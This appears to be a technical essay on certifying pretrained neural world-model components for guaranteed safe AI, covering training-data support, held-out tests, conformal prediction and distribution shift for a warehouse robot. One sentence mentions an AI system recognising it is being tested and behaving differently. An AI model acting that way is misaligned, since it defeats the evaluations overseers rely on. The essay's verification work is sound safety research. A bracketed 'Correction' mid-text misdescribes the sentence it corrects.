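# Validating pretrained world-model components by testing instead of by their training data

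## Why the training data of a pretrained component cannot anchor a guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a program checks an AI system's plans against a mathematical description of the world and allows only those that meet a written safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family, comparing it with the exceptionally strict safety certification that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass. The British research agency ARIA based its Safeguarded AI programme on the same idea. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis in early 2024 was that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The thinking behind the programme has since changed, and ARIA now funds, among other things, an open-source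 toolkit meant to let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts.

### World model, specification, verifier

The framework has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description that predicts the effects of an action on the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. A *verifier* supplies evidence that the system meets the specification. The best evidence is a formal proof. Without one, the verifier can give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computing time.

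The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model predicts that a stack of cartons will stay standing after a push, and the real stack topples, the proof is still valid for the model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible outcomes. They also give a formula for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that a verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent when ε is one in a thousand and about 99 percent when ε is one in ten thousand. Finding a credible value for ε is much harder than calculating the bound.

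How hard depends on what kind of world model it is, and the framework grades these by how much safety they would give if they worked:

- Level 0: no world model at all, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which people can run but cannot read.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature.
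- Level 3: causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5: again no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

A neural network that predicts the next few seconds of video sits at Level 1, a low grade, because many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently incorrect in novel situations, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that learned models often lack the things a safety engineer needs, such as operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds.

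### A warehouse robot

One system may mix levels, and in practice this causes the difficulty. For example, a robot might move cartons and soft parcels between shelves in a warehouse where people also walk. Its world model is a *probabilistic program*, ordinary code that draws some of its values at random, so running it many times gives a spread of possible futures. Most of the code is hand-written physics, such as the arm's reach, gravity, and a range for the wheels' grip on a dusty floor. An engineer can read each of these lines and object to any that seem wrong.

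One line instead calls a neural network that receives a camera image and a planned push or grasp, and returns the positions of the nearby objects a second later. Nobody has good equations for a half-empty parcel sliding off another parcel, so the engineers downloaded a network that somebody else had trained on video. Such a network is a *pretrained component*, meaning it was trained earlier, usually by another party, and is used unchanged as one part of a world model. The specification might require that the probability of anything landing in the walkway stay below one in a thousand per plan. To check this, the verifier needs to know how often the network is wrong, and by how much. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that verification pipelines typically require either a known model or conservative bounds on the dynamics. The hand-written lines can meet that requirement, but somebody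 has to find a bound for the network call.

### The argument from training support

The natural place to look is the training data. A network should do well on situations like those it learned from, and the *training support* is the range of situations that the data used to train a component could have contained. The term *question* will stand for one input to the component, here an image together with a planned action. A *support-based guarantee* is then a guarantee that holds only for questions shown to lie within the training support. The argument for it runs as follows:

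1. Write down the distribution from which the training data came.
2. Show that the question at hand lies within its support.
3. Bound the network's error on such questions.
4. Keep the planner from asking any others.

Roboticists have carried this through in full. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, start from a network that predicts a robot's next state and from the complete list of its training points, each a state with a control command. Around the points where the network did reasonably well they draw balls of a fixed radius, and the union of these balls is the "trusted domain". Inside it they bound the error by

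E = L × b + e.

Here e is the largest error on any training point in the domain, and b is the greatest distance from any place in the domain to the nearest training point. L is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the error can change with distance from a known point. In a one-dimensional illustration, b = 0.3633, e = 0.1161 and L = 0.1919, which gives an error bound E = Lb + e of about 0.186. The planner aims only at states at least E inside the border of the trusted domain, so the real robot stays within the domain even when the prediction is off by E. Knuth and colleagues demonstrated the method on learned models of a quadrotor and a seven-jointed arm. A baseline planner that used the same models but ignored the error bound could fail to hold its course and become unsafe. A sequel, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), lets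 the bound vary from place to place, so plans can keep to regions where the error is low.

This is about as good as the support-based argument gets, but it still requires the real dynamics to be deterministic. L is an estimate that exceeds the true value with a probability the user picks, and strictly speaking this holds only in the limit of many samples. The full guarantee depends on three such estimates, so choosing 95 percent for each leaves about 86 percent for the whole. Even with every training point available, the guarantee also depends on new, independent measurements of the real system near those points, which the method needs to estimate L.

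### Where the argument breaks

Both b and e refer to training points. The warehouse engineers do not have them, and there are several distinct reasons why.

Developers often do not publish their training data. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if outsiders have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if they have no sample. They write that the last two cases are frequent in the pretraining of large models, especially proprietary language and video models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier, and training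 data was among the most opaque topics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also records a decline in transparency for 2025.

The index is indirect evidence here, since it covers general-purpose models and leaves out most makers of robot simulators. But its indicators show that even good disclosure is not enough. They include the five largest sources of each kind of data, the total size, and the mix of domains. Even if a company disclosed all of this truthfully, the engineers could not compute b, which depends on the individual data points. Only the indicators on outside access to the data and on replicability come close to what the argument requires.

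Even if the developer publishes all the training data, its size is an obstacle. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on a current video world model, describes an intermediate training stage that teaches the model how actions and video relate. That stage alone used 8.4 million episodes, or 61,300 hours. Its curators also filtered out clips with unreliable camera tracking, such as those with excessive jitter, so the support has gaps that a list of sources would not reveal. The geometric approach that Knuth and colleagues used also does not scale to images. A quadrotor state in their experiment has six dimensions, while a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 900,000, and the number of balls needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Moreover, two pictures of the same shelf under different lamps may be further apart, pixel by pixel, than pictures of two different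 shelves. Engineers can measure distance in a more meaningful feature space, but another network has to supply the features, and they then need a guarantee for that network too.

Even a training set large enough to cover nearly every input leaves the error bound unchanged, because a case can lie within the support of the data and still be rare. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis on how representation learning works, argues that pretraining sets are so large that a test sample from outside them is very unlikely. It concludes that it is enough to study subpopulation shift, where familiar kinds of case appear in new proportions. That may well be right about most inputs, and it would nearly settle the second step of the argument, but rare cases can still have a high error rate. In the Cosmos 3 action data, video from cameras worn by people makes up 67.4 percent of the hours, while robotics, the share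 that matters for the warehouse, makes up 8.7 percent. If such a model erred on one question in a hundred, averaged over all those hours, and every error fell in the robotics share, the error rate there would be above 11 percent.

Large models are also trained in several stages. Wang and colleagues stress that each stage has its own distribution and support, so an input may be well covered by one stage's data but not by another's. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a family of models that includes a pretrained base, a post-trained base, and versions for driving and for particular robots. Each round of training changes the weights, and therefore the error at every point, including the points from earlier rounds. A value of e measured on the base model therefore no longer applies to the robot version. The argument requires us to start by writing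 down the training distribution, but these models have a sequence of distributions, and the argument provides no way to combine them.

### Why the network's own uncertainty does not help

Many networks output some measure of confidence. If low confidence reliably marked unfamiliar inputs, engineers could discard the low-confidence predictions and perhaps do without the training data.

A single network tends to be overconfident on inputs from outside its training distribution, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), and the usual remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. Someone who has downloaded one finished network often cannot do this. A method that measures only the spread between models also cannot detect a bias they share. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble on artificial data from a known curve, part of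 which was hard to learn. In that part, the smoothing that training imposes made the networks systematically wrong in the same way. Their disagreement therefore stayed low, and the estimate counted the misfit as noise in the data when there was almost none.

A more basic problem, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is that a classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label to assign, not whether the input came from the training distribution. They also trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using the distance between its internal features. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the classifier to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Larger models and ensembles did not remove the problem. The result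 applies to networks that predict motion only by analogy, since they may learn richer features than classifiers do. But if such a network was trained only on full cartons, little in its training required it to represent how full a carton is.

The best case for self-reported uncertainty comes from robotics. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a video model together with a probe that estimates how likely each patch of a generated frame is to be accurate. They then filmed 50 real robot trajectories under conditions unlike the training set, ten each for changed backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper appearance. The probe's heat maps picked out the regions where the model had invented things, which is encouraging evidence that a network can sometimes flag unfamiliar input. But Mei and colleagues state that the theoretical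 guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution. To rely on the confidence score as a guarantee, the engineers would first have to show that their question lies within that distribution, which is what they wanted to use the score to determine. Adjusting the score on familiar data may not solve the problem, because *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that such calibration can make the estimates worse on unfamiliar data.

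What does support the method outside its training distribution is the 50 trajectories, and those are a test.

### Tests in place of training data

Three kinds of evidence can take the place of the missing training data. A *held-out test* compares the component's predictions with real outcomes not used to train or choose it. A test against a *trusted simulator* compares the predictions with the output of an independent computation accepted as the reference within stated limits. A *runtime monitor* compares the predictions with the sensor readings that follow during operation. When the two diverge, it hands control to a *fallback*, a simpler controller that engineers have already judged safe.

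For the warehouse, a held-out test would mean filming several thousand pushes and grasps and comparing each prediction with where the parcels went. The engineers wouldn't need to know what the network was trained on, but they would need to know which conditions they had filmed. The question of support therefore returns, but now it concerns data that they have and can examine. The *validation domain* is the range of conditions under which someone has tested the component, and the *deployment distribution* is the distribution of queries the component receives in use. If the robot's queries stay within the validation domain and come in roughly the same proportions as in the test, the measured error rate is evidence of how often the component will be wrong in use. Otherwise, the engineers still lack a basis for a guarantee.

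Dalrymple and colleagues are wary of resting safety on empirical evaluation because, they argue, it relies on the test inputs being sufficiently similar to those in deployment. They accept that a million safe miles suggest that a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles, but only in the same operating domain, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Inputs also drift over long horizons, and powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, though this worry applies more to a capable agent than to a network that predicts where parcels slide. As a historical example, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

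The bridge example also supports testing, because a theory of bridges contains numbers, such as the strength of a given steel, that engineers measure with testing machines.

 

[Correction: the sentence above slipped into the first person, and should read: "The bridge example cuts both ways, since a theory of bridges contains numbers such as the strength of a given steel, and those come out of testing machines."]

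The framework allows for such numbers. Its Level 2 relies on testing a learned model against models from the scientific literature, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring at runtime for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. Their objection applies most strongly to tests of a whole AI system that are the only evidence for its safety. A test of one component inside a world model only has to supply an ε for a single line of code, while the verifier handles the rest, but deployment must still resemble the test.

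They also concede, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model, that any strategy for safe AI must rest on some beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, but they argue that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The assumption behind the network call can be made explicit too. In the warehouse program, it might read, "On questions like those we filmed, the predicted position is off by more than five centimetres at most once in a thousand calls." An auditor can check both numbers against the recordings. It is harder to check whether new questions are "like those we filmed", and the guarantee now depends on that similarity where it was supposed to depend on the training distribution.

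## What a held-out test proves about a fixed predictor

The auditor claims that the parcel network is off by more than five centimetres in at most one call in a thousand. This is a claim about a proportion. Factory inspectors estimate such proportions from samples without knowing how the machine that made the parts works. The same statistics apply to a neural network, provided nobody changes it during the test.

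### The error rate as an unknown proportion

Suppose the engineers freeze the network's weights and then draw n new pushes and grasps at random from the kind of work the robot will do. They film each one and count an error whenever the prediction misses by more than five centimetres. With its weights fixed, the network is simply a function, and every draw has the same probability p of producing an error. The training data helped to determine which function it is, and therefore the value of p. But the distribution of the error count depends only on p and n, so the engineers can draw conclusions about p while knowing nothing about the training. They could not use the training cases for this, because training adjusted the weights to fit those very cases. (With a downloaded network, it can be hard to make sure that none of the test cases were among them.)

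A test without any errors is the easiest to analyse. Its probability is (1 − p)^n. If p were above 1 percent, this would be less than 0.99^n, which drops below 5 percent once

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

After 299 cases without an error, the engineers can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 percent. This means that a network with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular network's error rate is at most 1 percent need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how common bad networks are.

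As a rule of thumb, n test cases without an error support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a bound of one in a thousand takes 2,995 error-free cases, and one in a billion would take about three billion. If one error occurs, a bound of 1 percent can still be supported, but it takes 473 cases instead of about 300. The rule also makes the self-driving example of Dalrymple and colleagues more precise. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so 95 percent confidence in a lower rate would take about three million failure-free miles.

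Engineers may also want to know how large the errors are on average. If every error lies between 0 and some maximum B, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≤ measured mean + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 5,000 pushes and errors capped at one metre, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 1.7 centimetres. The inequality holds for any distribution between the two limits, so it is loose when errors are rare. For 299 cases without an error, it bounds the error rate at about 7 percent, while the exact calculation gives 1 percent. An average is also a poor basis for a safety claim, because a network with a mean error of two centimetres could be exact on 98 pushes in a hundred and off by a metre on the other two.

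### Split conformal prediction

The zero-failure test fixes a tolerance and measures how often the network exceeds it. It is often more useful to fix the frequency and measure the tolerance, and *split conformal prediction* does this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, describe the algorithm. For a network that somebody else has already trained, it runs as follows:

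1. Collect a *calibration set* of n held-out cases.
2. Compute the network's error on each case.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new question, return every outcome that lies within q of the network's prediction.

The result is a *prediction set*, and the probability that it contains the true outcome is its *coverage*, here at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90 percent, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is four centimetres, the prediction set is a disc of radius four centimetres centred on the predicted position.

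The proof assumes that the unknown error of the next push and the 99 known errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the 100 errors would not change their joint distribution. Then, ties aside, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls inside the disc if its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The only assumption about the network is that it stayed fixed. A very bad network therefore also gets 90 percent coverage, but its disc may be too large to be useful.

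Coverage of 99.9 percent requires at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999, q is the largest error among them. With fewer cases, k exceeds n, and the only valid prediction set contains every possible outcome. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects the method to the older tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks, and the zero-failure bound fits the same scheme. If the engineers use the largest of 299 errors as their radius, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of future errors will be smaller.

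### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 90 percent figure is an average over calibration sets as well as new pushes, but the engineers have only one calibration set. If that set happens to contain mostly easy pushes, the radius will be too small for every later prediction.

True coverage depends on which calibration cases are drawn, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give its exact distribution. For 99 independent calibration cases without ties, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 3 percentage points. About one calibration set in seventeen leads to a true coverage below 85 percent.

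More data narrows the spread, to about 0.3 points with 10,000 cases. Alternatively, the engineers can accept a larger radius. If they take the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, about 97 in 100 calibration sets give a true coverage of at least 90 percent. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) starts from a stated confidence and calculates the calibration set size it requires.

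These refinements require independent cases, whereas exchangeability is enough for the average. If the engineers film 99 pushes in one afternoon, all with parcels from the same delivery, they have far fewer than 99 independent cases.

### An average over questions

A more serious gap is that even perfectly measured coverage can hide errors concentrated in dangerous cases. Suppose one push in a hundred involves a half-empty parcel on the shelf edge above the walkway, and the network is always wrong about these pushes and exactly right about all the others. Its 1 percent error rate meets a requirement of "at most 1 percent". If a 90 percent prediction set is calibrated on 99 cases, about one of them would be a dangerous push, and the method discards the nine largest errors. The radius would therefore be close to zero, and the set would miss the true outcome every time a parcel was about to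 fall on someone.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same gap with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

The engineers would prefer a guarantee that, for any image and any planned push, the prediction set contains the true outcome with 90 percent probability. Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), showed that no practical method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when inputs vary continuously, because its prediction sets would have infinite expected size.

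Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, put here in warehouse terms. Let x be any image and y any outcome, even an absurd one such as the parcel landing ten metres away. Suppose a second world matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability η, the camera delivers exactly x and the parcel lands at y. The exact image x otherwise has probability zero, so in that world x always leads to y. A method with 90 percent coverage for every input must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90 percent of the time in that world. But n test cases from the two worlds differ with probability at most nη, so in the real world the set for x must include y with probability at least 90 percent minus nη. Since η can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 90 percent. Since y was arbitrary, the same holds for every place where a parcel could conceivably land.

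The theorem applies to well-behaved distributions as much as to strange ones, because the method has to guard against strange distributions even when the actual one is well behaved. Assuming smoothness would rule out the isolated jump at x. The error bound of Knuth and colleagues uses such an assumption in the form of a Lipschitz constant, and the engineers would have to justify the constant's value for a network that takes images.

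Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 90 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of all questions. A crude way to meet it is to miss at most 0.1δ of all questions, because then at most 10 percent of any such subgroup is missed, even if all the misses fall there. For subgroups of 1 percent, this means 99.9 percent coverage overall, which requires at least 999 calibration cases and a radius set by the very worst errors. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better.

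Getting a guarantee for a dangerous group takes much less testing if the engineers can identify the group beforehand. They can sort questions into bins before they look at the calibration data and compute a separate radius for each bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then holds within every bin. With 99 calibration pushes at the shelf edge, that group gets its own 90 percent guarantee. Random sampling would take about 9,900 pushes to collect those 99, but the engineers can stage them instead, as long as the staged pushes are like the real ones.

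Bins protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. The engineers could instead ask for coverage among all images that resemble the current one, whichever image that is. Barber and colleagues show, in a version of their theorem for exchangeable data, that the crude method is again essentially the best if "resemble" means lying within some distance in a space of at least 2n + 1 dimensions. Each camera image has more than 900,000 dimensions, so any test with fewer than about 460,000 cases is too small to do much better than the crude method. The engineers would have to define similarity by a few well-chosen features, such as how full a parcel is and how far it sits from the edge.

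### From one step to a whole plan

A plan may call the network n = 100 times. At an error rate ε of 1 percent per step, the lower bound (1 − ε)^n from Dalrymple and colleagues is only 37 percent.

The product is valid if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that all the earlier steps were free of errors. A held-out test of single pushes measures only the average error rate over pushes, which is a weaker condition. Suppose every plan of 100 pushes contains exactly one push at the shelf edge, at a random point, and the network fails only on that push. Its error rate is 1 percent, yet every plan contains an error. If the network instead fails at every step of one plan in a hundred and makes no errors in the rest, its error rate is still 1 percent, but 99 percent of plans are free of errors. A one-step error rate of 1 percent is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 99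 percent of these plans being free of errors.

What the average does support is the *union bound*. The expected number of errors in a plan is n times the average error rate, and the probability of at least one error cannot be greater than that. So

P(no error in n steps) ≥ 1 − nε,

however the errors depend on one another. At ε = 1 percent and n = 100 the bound is zero, which is correct for the plans that always include the shelf edge. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on the union bound for the same reason, since the product form is exact only for independent errors and otherwise holds only under particular kinds of positive dependence. Giving up the product costs little when errors are rare. At ε = 0.01 percent, the two bounds for 100 steps differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

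The union bound requires more calibration data with prediction sets. To cover all 100 steps together with 95 percent probability, each step needs 99.95 percent coverage. That takes at least 1,999 calibration cases, and with exactly 1,999 the radius is the largest error among them.

Errors also feed on each other. From the second step on, the network has to start from a predicted scene instead of a photographed one. If the network can magnify a difference in its input by a factor L at each step, and its own error is at most e, the total after K steps can reach

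e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

With e at one centimetre and L = 1.1, the bound is 16 centimetres after ten steps and more than 11 metres after fifty. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) states that this bound requires e to bound the one-step error everywhere the rollout goes. A mean test error does not meet that condition. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces e with a conformal radius and combines the steps with a union bound, so ten steps with 99 percent radii give a joint guarantee of 90 percent.

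Testing whole trajectories avoids most of this. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) plan parking manoeuvres for a car and for a tractor with a trailer, using a frozen world model that predicts from camera images. For each of 1,000 calibration trajectories, they record the largest error at any step and in any coordinate, after scaling the errors to make steps and coordinates comparable. For 95 percent coverage, they use the 951st smallest of these errors to set the width of a tube around each new predicted path. The tube contains the entire real path with probability at least 95 percent. Dependence between steps doesn't matter because the unit of the test is a trajectory, and the recorded errors already include what accumulates over the steps. The proof requires only that the model was fixed before calibration, so it would also apply to a downloaded model, although Kim and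 colleagues trained their own.

Testing whole trajectories need not take more pushes than testing single pushes. By the union bound, at least 99 percent of 100-push plans will be free of errors if the error rate per push, ε, is at most 0.01 percent. Showing this takes 29,956 single pushes without an error. Testing whole plans supports the same claim with 299 error-free plans, or 29,900 pushes, but the result holds only for plans that are like the tested ones and no longer than them.

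### How far ahead a guarantee can reach

The tubes of Kim and colleagues extend 4.8 to 6.4 seconds into the future. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) puts the certified horizon of classical simplified models at tens of seconds and describes the much longer rollouts of learned models as "empirical, not certified". The useful range can also be short when measured directly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested whether ranking by predicted outcomes places an expert's next five control steps above 100 random alternatives. With a five-step rollout, no model's predictions did this reliably when the target was the end of the task. In six tasks, the ranking still worked for a target 20 steps away, the furthest intermediate target tested, and longer rollouts changed this limit.

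Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, tries to derive the horizon from the structure of the network. The certificate covers networks with an exact symmetry, where rotating the input scene rotates the prediction by the same amount. If the real dynamics share the symmetry, the error is the same in a rotated scene as in the original, so testing one scene also measures the error in its rotated versions, though that error may still be large.

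When the symmetry is only approximate, the two errors differ by a discrepancy ε, and its growth depends on the dynamics. If neighbouring states diverge exponentially at rate λ, the discrepancy reaches a fixed tolerance after roughly ln(1/ε)/λ steps. At λ = 0.1, a network with a tenth of the discrepancy takes only 23 more steps to reach that tolerance. If neighbouring states stay the same distance apart, the discrepancy grows in proportion to time, and if they converge, it levels off.

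Most downloaded networks have no such symmetry. Wang derives a candidate horizon for these from how the network amplifies small differences, then checks it against held-out rollouts. In public checkpoints of TD-MPC2, a family of learned control models, the candidate was well calibrated for some models and too optimistic for others, and larger models were not consistently better. So even the structural approach relies on a held-out test when a component's origin is unknown.

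### Using the result inside a verifier

A planner can use a test result by replacing the component's single prediction with its prediction set and requiring the plan to be safe for every outcome in the set. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for vehicles with known dynamics and a neural network that estimates their state. The method first computes a conformal bound on the network's error over whole trajectories. It then uses ordinary worst-case verification to calculate every state the vehicle could reach while the error stays within that bound. If the real vehicle ever leaves the calculated region, the error must have exceeded its bound at some earlier point, and the probability of that is at most α. To keep the region small, the method divides the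 state space into parts with separate bounds, because the error can depend on the state, for example when a camera image blurs at high speed.

Kim and colleagues apply the idea during planning. Their program accepts a manoeuvre only if every position in the tube is free of collisions and the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. They saw no violations in 288 parking trials. With the check switched off, 34.4 percent of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. With the check on but the tube shrunk to a single predicted path, unsafe episodes returned in two of the three settings. The tube did not reduce tractor-trailer success, which was 82.3 percent with it and 72.9 percent without it.

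If the trials count as independent random draws, the zero-failure rule puts the violation rate at no more than about 1 percent across all 288 clean trials, or 3 percent for each setting of 96 trials. The theorem is narrower than the experiment. It covers errors in predicted motion but not in the detected obstacles, and it applies to a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning. It is also "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner", and the tractor-trailer planner samples 640 candidates in each of six rounds. Such an extensive search may give the predictor inputs unlike those in the calibration set. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) found that, with the same predictor, a strong shift in a robot's actions cut the coverage of nominal 90 percent sets to 55.0 percent.

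The other way is to keep the tolerance fixed and add the component's error rate to the probability of failure:

P(real violation) ≤ P(violation in the model) + P(component error during the plan).

Suppose the warehouse verifier allows for errors of up to five centimetres in each network call and computes a violation probability of 0.04 percent per plan. The specification permits 0.1 percent, so errors above five centimetres may occur in at most 0.06 percent of plans. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the engineers need 4,992 complete plans without one such error. Prediction sets require the same addition, because the real outcome can fall outside the set with probability α. A 95 percent tube like the one in the parking experiments would add 5 percent, fifty times the total the warehouse specification allows.

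## What remains of the guarantee when the deployed system asks different questions

A held-out test bounds the network's error on questions in the same mix as the filmed ones, but a planner can produce a different mix. Suppose a technician drove the arm by remote control while the engineers filmed, and only one push in a hundred was fast. The planner has to finish the shift on time, so it makes one push in ten fast. If the network errs on 0.1 percent of slow pushes and 5 percent of fast ones, its overall error rate rises from about 0.15 to 0.59 percent, even though its weights and the physics of the parcels are unchanged.

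The change also compounds. Fast pushes leave parcels where slow ones never did, so the later camera images differ from the filmed ones too.

### The density ratio

Mittal and Gupta split this change into two factors. Describe each question by a state s, here the camera image, and an action a, here the push. During filming, states arise with density d_b(s) and the technician chooses a push with density π_b(a | s). In deployment the densities are d_t(s) and π_t(a | s). The outcome y follows the same law K(y | s, a) in both, since a parcel's motion depends on the push and not on who chose it. The density of a complete case is therefore

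- filmed: d_b(s) × π_b(a | s) × K(y | s, a)
- deployed: d_t(s) × π_t(a | s) × K(y | s, a)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels K and leaves

w(s, a) = [d_t(s) / d_b(s)] × [π_t(a | s) / π_b(a | s)].

This is the *density ratio*, which measures how much more often a question arises in deployment than in the test data. It is a state factor times an action factor. In the example it is 10 for fast pushes and 0.9/0.99 (about 0.91) for slow ones. The ratio doesn't depend on the outcome, so the engineers can estimate it from questions alone, before they know how any prediction turned out.

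When both policies start from the same states, the state factor is 1 for the first push. After that, both factors matter. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers only single steps. Weighting whole plans is harder because the action ratios multiply over the steps. If the planner is 1.1 times as likely as the technician to choose each of 100 pushes, the whole plan gets a weight of about 13,800.

### Weighted conformal prediction

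Split conformal prediction sorts the calibration errors and counts each one once. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a version that weights each error in proportion to its density ratio. It also weights the new question in the same way, treating its error as infinite because its outcome is not yet known. The radius is the smallest error at which the running total of the weights reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight. When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

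Suppose ten of 1,000 filmed pushes were fast, and the network made its ten largest errors on them. For 90 percent coverage, the ordinary method discards the 99 largest errors, so the fast pushes don't affect the radius. With weights, the ten fast pushes count for 100 of 1,000 units and the slow ones for 900. Including the new question's weight raises the threshold just above 900, so the radius increases to the smallest fast-push error. This restores 90 percent coverage in deployment, though still only on average over slow and fast pushes.

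If the weights are exactly right, coverage in deployment is at least 1 − α. With estimated weights, Mittal and Gupta prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

Q is the true deployment distribution, and Q̂ is the one that the estimated weights imply. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The estimated weights are exactly correct for Q̂, so the sets have their full guaranteed coverage under Q̂. Coverage is the probability that the outcome falls inside the set, so it changes by at most TV(Q, Q̂) when Q replaces Q̂. The argument requires the engineers to estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration set. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) contains an earlier bound of the same kind, for predicting what a treatment would do to a person.

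A classifier can estimate the weights. The engineers mix equal numbers of filmed and deployed questions and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a question probability h of coming from deployment, the question's weight is the estimated ratio h/(1 − h), which is 9 when h = 0.9.

Nobody can compute the distance term without knowing Q. Mittal and Gupta bound it by how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, but this bound is loose. In the hardest case of their experiment, it guaranteed 66.5 percent coverage when actual coverage was 90.9 percent.

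### A test on a released robot model

That experiment used a published checkpoint of DINO-WM, a world model that predicts features of the next camera image, without changing its weights. The data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a physical Franka robot arm picked, pushed and folded things. Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the model's error. They then drew calibration cases that favoured small movements and deployment cases that favoured large ones, at four strengths of this bias, with 500 calibration draws at each strength. The prediction sets had a nominal coverage of 90 percent.

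| Distance between test and deployment (total variation) | Coverage, ordinary sets | Coverage, reweighted sets | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting restored coverage at every shift strength but reduced the *effective sample size*, shown in the last column. This is (Σw)² / Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. Under the strongest shift, the true weights ranged from 0.05 to 20, so a few large movements determined the radius, and 500 draws were about as informative as 73 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the result a loss of reliability, meaning that actual coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next.

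Capping the weights at five raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8 percent. The capped weights were correct for a distribution 18.7 percentage points away from the real one.

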